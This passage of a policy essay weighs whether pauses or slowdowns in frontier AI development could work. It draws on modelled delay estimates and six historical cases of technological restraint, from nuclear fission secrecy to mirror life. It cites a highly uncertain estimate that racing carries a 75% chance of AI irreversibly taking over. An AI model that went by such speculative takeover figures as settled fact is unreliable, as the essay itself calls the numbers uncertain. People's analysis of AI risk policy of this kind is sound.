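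Uncertainty about the speed of AI progress is much larger than any of these delays. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) modifies the AI Futures Project's model to separate research that does well on tests from research that proves valuable in the real world. In the modified model, AIs can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027 if they learn to judge real-world value as quickly as they learn to predict which small experiments will work at scale, or by February 2029 if they learn it much more slowly. That 20-month gap is four times the longest delay in the table. A waiting period would probably achieve less in the slower case, but there would also be more time without one.

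### One or two years, or many

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which he thinks could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers spent it on alignment. Lifland estimates that the longer waiting period Amodei proposes would provide 3.5 to 5 months, or roughly 15% to 40% of that time. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not provide a year or two, whether or not that would be enough.

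A longer wait could delay superintelligence further. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 14-day wait delays it by about 2.6 days, and each day of a 60-day wait by about 2.1. At the latter rate, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months, and probably longer, since the delay gained per day seems to fall as the wait lengthens. The AI Futures Project has suggested nine months.

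The project has also suggested limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities research. Requiring them to use all of it to serve customers would amount to a pause, although people could still look for more efficient methods. The project sees a drawback in fixed shares, because they delay progress mostly while AI is still relatively weak. Time is more valuable later, when the risks are higher and AIs are better at helping with alignment. A rule against using recent models for research slows progress more at that later stage.

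Whatever the method, the AI Futures Project thinks American restraint can gain at most about a year unless China also slows down. That would cover the lower end of Amodei's range but not the upper end, and it falls far short of the many years the project thinks safety requires. Lifland does not believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them.

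A year might still be worth having. In an example whose numbers the project calls highly uncertain, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and careful regulation by the United States alone reduces that to around 40% while keeping America ahead of China. A 40% chance is still far from safe, but if the example is even roughly right, restraint far too brief to solve the problem could prevent much of the danger.

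The value of a short delay also depends on when developers use it. The AI Futures Project would start aggressive pacing no later than when AI can fully automate software engineering. That could be soon, since Lifland and colleagues forecast that without a deliberate slowdown AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. In the summer the project's members disagreed about whether to start immediately, but the project now favours pausing as soon as possible. Waiting preserves the lead for the most dangerous period, as Alexander wants, but by then a government may have changed its mind, or companies may have passed the milestone before anyone agrees that they have. Starting early would set a precedent and give companies practice. It would also use up less of the lead than it seems to if faster progress would only have given thieves better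 models to steal.

A company can also limit how much of its lead it risks. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a frontier lab stop capabilities research, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if others don't pause in response. He admits that the company would have to judge ambiguous evidence about whether its rivals were responding, which companies are not used to doing. It would also have to judge quickly, because a lab with a six-week lead that gave its rivals a month to respond would have about two weeks left.

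## What past restraint in other technologies shows

In each of the six cases below, some of the scientists or governments able to pursue a dangerous technology tried to stop, or asked everyone to stop, sometimes knowing that others might carry on. None of these technologies could outwit the people who built it, so the cases are a better guide to how people behave under competition than to how dangerous AI is.

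### Secrecy about nuclear fission, 1939–40

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear chain reactions years before anyone knew how to start one. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), he proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought that his chain reaction would not work and that secrecy was alien to science.

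The danger became more concrete in early 1939, when physicists learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons, these could split more atoms, perhaps explosively. Only two groups were running the experiment that would settle whether neutrons came out, one at Columbia University in New York, where Szilard and Enrico Fermi worked, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris. Both found neutrons by mid-March. Fermi believed in open publication but agreed to delay the Columbia papers after Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. A laboratory in Washington and two prominent British physicists promised to cooperate. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French group to ask it to join.

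Joliot-Curie's group refused to keep its results secret, and published its estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April. Columbia then gave up on secrecy too. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy in principle, but several of his group's other reasons would be familiar to an AI company. They expected rivals to overtake them if they kept quiet, and they needed to be first in order to raise money for research on nuclear power. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also thought a bomb was many years away.

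Poor communication also contributed to the French refusal. In February Szilard had written to Joliot-Curie that he might send a cable about secrecy, and when none came for weeks, the French assumed he had dropped the idea. A mistaken press report then led them to think a Washington laboratory had already announced the key result. They refused partly because they thought the secret was already out, so the case resembles a stag hunt that fails for lack of assurance. Weart suggests they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or another leading scientist had written to them.

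The French paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research. By the end of 1939, the war had stopped scientists in Britain, Germany and France from publishing, but Americans were still doing so. Szilard asked the American government to organise censorship, and an admiral suggested that the physicists do it themselves.

In June 1940, as France was falling, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors and asked them to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on the subject. Columbia had already withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got this wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that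 they never had enough of.

The physicists' voluntary secrecy of 1940 held until compulsory wartime secrecy replaced it, but it restricted only publication. Research continued, and the Americans and British built the bomb. The closest equivalent in AI is a company that keeps its algorithms secret, which keeps followers further behind without slowing the leader. The physicists also gave up fairly little, because Breit expected to publish their papers later with the original dates, so they would still get the credit. A company that pauses has no similar way to recover lost sales.

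### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of nuclear weapons tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain continued. By early November, as talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva, all three had stopped without a treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the West did.

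The nuclear test moratorium lasted almost 34 months. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests that lasted little over two months and included the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States tested underground within two weeks but was not ready to resume atmospheric tests until the following April. President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

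During the pause in nuclear testing, each side could detect the other's large explosions but could not reliably detect preparations, which take months. Whoever prepared in secret would therefore be ahead when the pause ended. Very small tests were also hard to detect, and American scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran experiments with tiny nuclear yields that their government did not count as tests. A pause that covers only AI training runs has the same weakness, as Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining illustrates.

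France never joined the American and Soviet pause in nuclear testing. It exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by the following spring. The two superpowers kept to the pause for a year and a half after the first French test, although the Soviet Union later cited the French tests as a justification for resuming its own. France was too far behind to threaten either superpower, so this is some evidence that leading states can tolerate a distant follower. The pause ended when the Soviet Union thought it had more to gain from testing.

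In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Underground tests remained legal because the three countries could not agree on how to inspect for them. The treaty covered less than their earlier moratorium on testing but lasted far longer, probably because each side could check the other's compliance from outside its territory.

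### The pause on recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. The pause would last until researchers had assessed the hazards better or could prevent the molecules from spreading. The 11 signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique and had a great deal to gain from using it.

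The recombinant DNA pause lasted about seven months, until scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume under strict rules. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) says the moratorium was "universally observed", although many scientists objected to it. Berg led the effort, so he is not a neutral witness, but *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (Cook-Deegan, 1997) also reports no known violations. A biologist could have broken the pause in secret, but would have gained little from results they could not publish.

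The pause in recombinant DNA research had several advantages that a halt to AI development would lack. It covered particular experiments and might end at a planned meeting. The researchers themselves were the first people in danger. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that Berg had already dropped one of his own experiments because he could not be sure that he and his staff were safe. After official guidelines replaced the pause in 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, could also withhold money from anyone who ignored them.

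Competition soon tested those guidelines. In early 1977 two researchers in San Francisco cloned rat genes, one of them for insulin, using a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified, apparently because they misunderstood the rules. One of them destroyed the bacteria in March and repeated the work with certified material. Although the field was small and fairly open, the public learned of the breach only in September, more than six months later, from a reporter at the journal *Science*. Cook-Deegan thinks more scientists would have broken the rules if these had been stricter or less flexible. He compares the pause to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps, which he says is different from putting "a permanent governor on the engine".

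Biologists relaxed their limits on gene splicing as experience showed that the danger was very small, so nobody had to maintain restraint for decades while believing in a serious threat. Berg doubts that the same approach would settle later disputes, in which money and entrenched opinions matter more. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes tension between safety concerns and commercial aspirations even before the 1975 conference, but no company's survival yet depended on gene splicing.

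### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Asilomar conference did not discuss biological warfare, which Berg says seemed less urgent than laboratory safety. By then the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme.

In 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons regardless of what other countries did, and the U.S. military destroyed its stockpile. This was easier because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks and did not want poorer states to acquire a cheap alternative. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, extended the ban to every country that joined, but it provided for no routine inspections.

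The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositary governments, and it broke the treaty from the start. Its secret weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the programme was. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

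This case is strong evidence that a rival may continue in secret for nearly two decades after the other side has stopped. It does not show that the United States was wrong to stop, because the Soviet programme gave Moscow no decisive advantage. The United States has kept its promise for more than half a century, so long unilateral restraint is evidently possible for a state that has another way to defend itself. Such restraint would be much harder to justify if the rival's secret programme could produce something that made nuclear deterrence useless, as many people fear superintelligence would.

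The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk also shows the limits of self-interest as a restraint. It killed Soviet citizens, yet the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme for at least another decade. A treaty between states also could not restrain Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that was not a party to it.

### Editing human embryos

Scientists long found it easy to refrain from making genetic changes that children would inherit, because nobody could make them safely. Cook-Deegan writes that governments had ruled out such changes by the 1990s. Germany made them a crime, Britain refused to license them, and the American committee that reviewed gene therapy said it would "not at present entertain" proposals for them.

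CRISPR, a much cheaper and more precise editing method, made editing human embryos a practical possibility. In 2015 two groups of scientists, one of which included Berg, urged researchers not to create babies from edited embryos. An international summit that December said doing so would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Laboratory research on embryos continued.

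In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. He had forged ethics approval. Several American scientists had heard about his plans but did not alert the public. A third edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

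The restraint had lasted about three and a half years before one determined person broke it. He did not want to hurt anyone. He seems to have thought he was doing something good that others were too timid to try, which makes him a clear example of the unilateralist's curse. In a similar case in 1980, the American doctor Martin Cline broke American rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. He lost his position as department head and several grants. Cook-Deegan concludes that the prospect of fame is "powerfully seductive".

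Neither violation started a race. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos, and no wave of imitators followed He Jiankui. Society could punish the person responsible and strengthen the rule because the harm was confined to a few people. If the first violation produced an uncontrollable superintelligence, there might be nobody left to enforce the rule.

### The appeal against mirror life

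Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a mirror-image form, like a left hand and a right hand. Mirror bacteria would be made entirely of these reversed molecules. They might resist immune systems, antibiotics, and the viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check, so they could spread through people, animals and crops. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create them. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and gave the work up.

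The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that scientists had already raised the same concern in 1992. That warning was evidently not enough, since America's National Science Foundation awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells in 2019. The later warning came with a long technical report, and the people who issued it would otherwise have done the research.

According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), no group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism in July 2026. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) estimated that creating one was still perhaps 10 to 30 years away. Support for the appeal has spread across political divides. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly declared that such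 organisms should never be created. The British government has promised to work on the risk. A Carnegie Endowment group developing policy recommendations has a co-chair from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

So far, these steps rely mostly on persuasion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) hopes that voluntary commitments by scientists and funders will prepare the way for stronger government action. People also disagree about where to stop, because mirror molecules may make useful drugs. Some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, which a mirror cell would need to make its proteins, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). At a debate described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines instead of sweeping global rules.

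Nobody can yet make a mirror cell, so the restraint has not faced a serious test. It will face one if the work becomes cheap. Ireland quotes the United Nations' scientific advisory board warning that continued progress could widen "the range of actors who might attempt" to make one.

### How frontier AI compares

The table compares the cases on four conditions that seem likely to affect whether restraint holds. The entries are rough judgements.

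| Case | Actors able to go ahead | Visibility of cheating | Military or commercial value | Would harm fall on the violator? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy | Two groups at first, then several countries | High, since cheating meant publishing | Very high | Only indirectly, through war | Failed in 1939; held in America from 1940 |
| Test moratorium | Three states, then France | High for large tests, low for preparations | Very high | Partly, through fallout | Held for 34 months |
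| Recombinant DNA | A small number of laboratories | Moderate | Promising but distant | Yes, laboratory staff first | Held for about seven months, then gave way to rules |
| Biological weapons | Many states | Very low | Limited for nuclear powers | Partly, through leaks | America complied; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Embryo editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Low until somebody announces a birth | Modest, apart from fame | No, mainly on the children | One known violator after about three and a half years |
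| Mirror life | None yet | Uncertain | Low so far | Yes | No known attempt since 2024 |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, perhaps states | High for releases, low for internal work | Extremely high | Yes if control fails, otherwise mostly no | – |

Frontier AI has some things in common with the cases where restraint worked. Few developers can build the most capable models, and many of the warnings come from the people who build them, as they did before Asilomar. Developers also depend on advanced chips, which are scarce and controlled by others. Control over chips could provide the kind of leverage that research grants provided over biologists and journals over physicists, although a government would have to use it. If superintelligence proves impossible to control, it would also harm whoever built it.

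Having few actors is not enough, however. Szilard's plan failed in 1939 with only two groups involved, and the test moratorium collapsed with three main participants. In both cases the technology was extremely valuable and at least one participant thought it would lose too much by waiting. The same is true of AI, whose commercial value is far greater than that of gene splicing in 1974 or mirror life now. A developer can also work in secret, either by preparing its next model during a pause, as the Soviet Union prepared its tests, or by running a hidden programme while publicly promising restraint. But a large data centre is easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory.

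The risk of harming themselves deters people from breaking a restraint only if they believe the risk is real. In 1974, biologists took the risk to themselves seriously enough to wait a few months and learn more, whereas AI developers disagree about how great the risk is.

The history is therefore more encouraging about short, narrow pauses than about permanent abstention. A pause of several months to test a particular danger, with clear conditions for ending it, would resemble the recombinant DNA moratorium. Holding back for many years in a close race would be much more like the nuclear test moratorium, whose participants reached a lasting agreement only when they limited it to what they could verify. Mirror life may eventually provide a better precedent for abstention, but the technology is still too far away to provide one now.

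None of the six cases directly tests restraint against someone who wants mass death. He Jiankui and Martin Cline wanted recognition, and the Soviet government wanted to survive. The cases show that well-meaning people and ordinary governments can defeat restraint, but not how often a malicious actor would.

### What six cases cannot show

Six cases cannot establish a general rule. The four conditions in the table could occur in 16 combinations even if each were simply present or absent, and six cases can cover at most six of those. The cases also differ in many other ways, and they influenced one another. Berg helped lead the 1974 pause and then signed one of the 2015 appeals on embryos, so the two efforts are similar partly because the same people tried the same approach.

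The record also overrepresents restraint that caused an argument, because people who quietly abandon a dangerous project leave little for historians to find. Berg dropped a gene-splicing experiment in the early 1970s after a colleague telephoned to object. This is well known largely because he went on to lead a public moratorium and win a Nobel Prize. A less famous scientist who did the same might have told nobody, and a company that shelves a risky model has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Successful cheating is just as easy to miss, and the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a success for much longer without Pasechnik and the other defectors.
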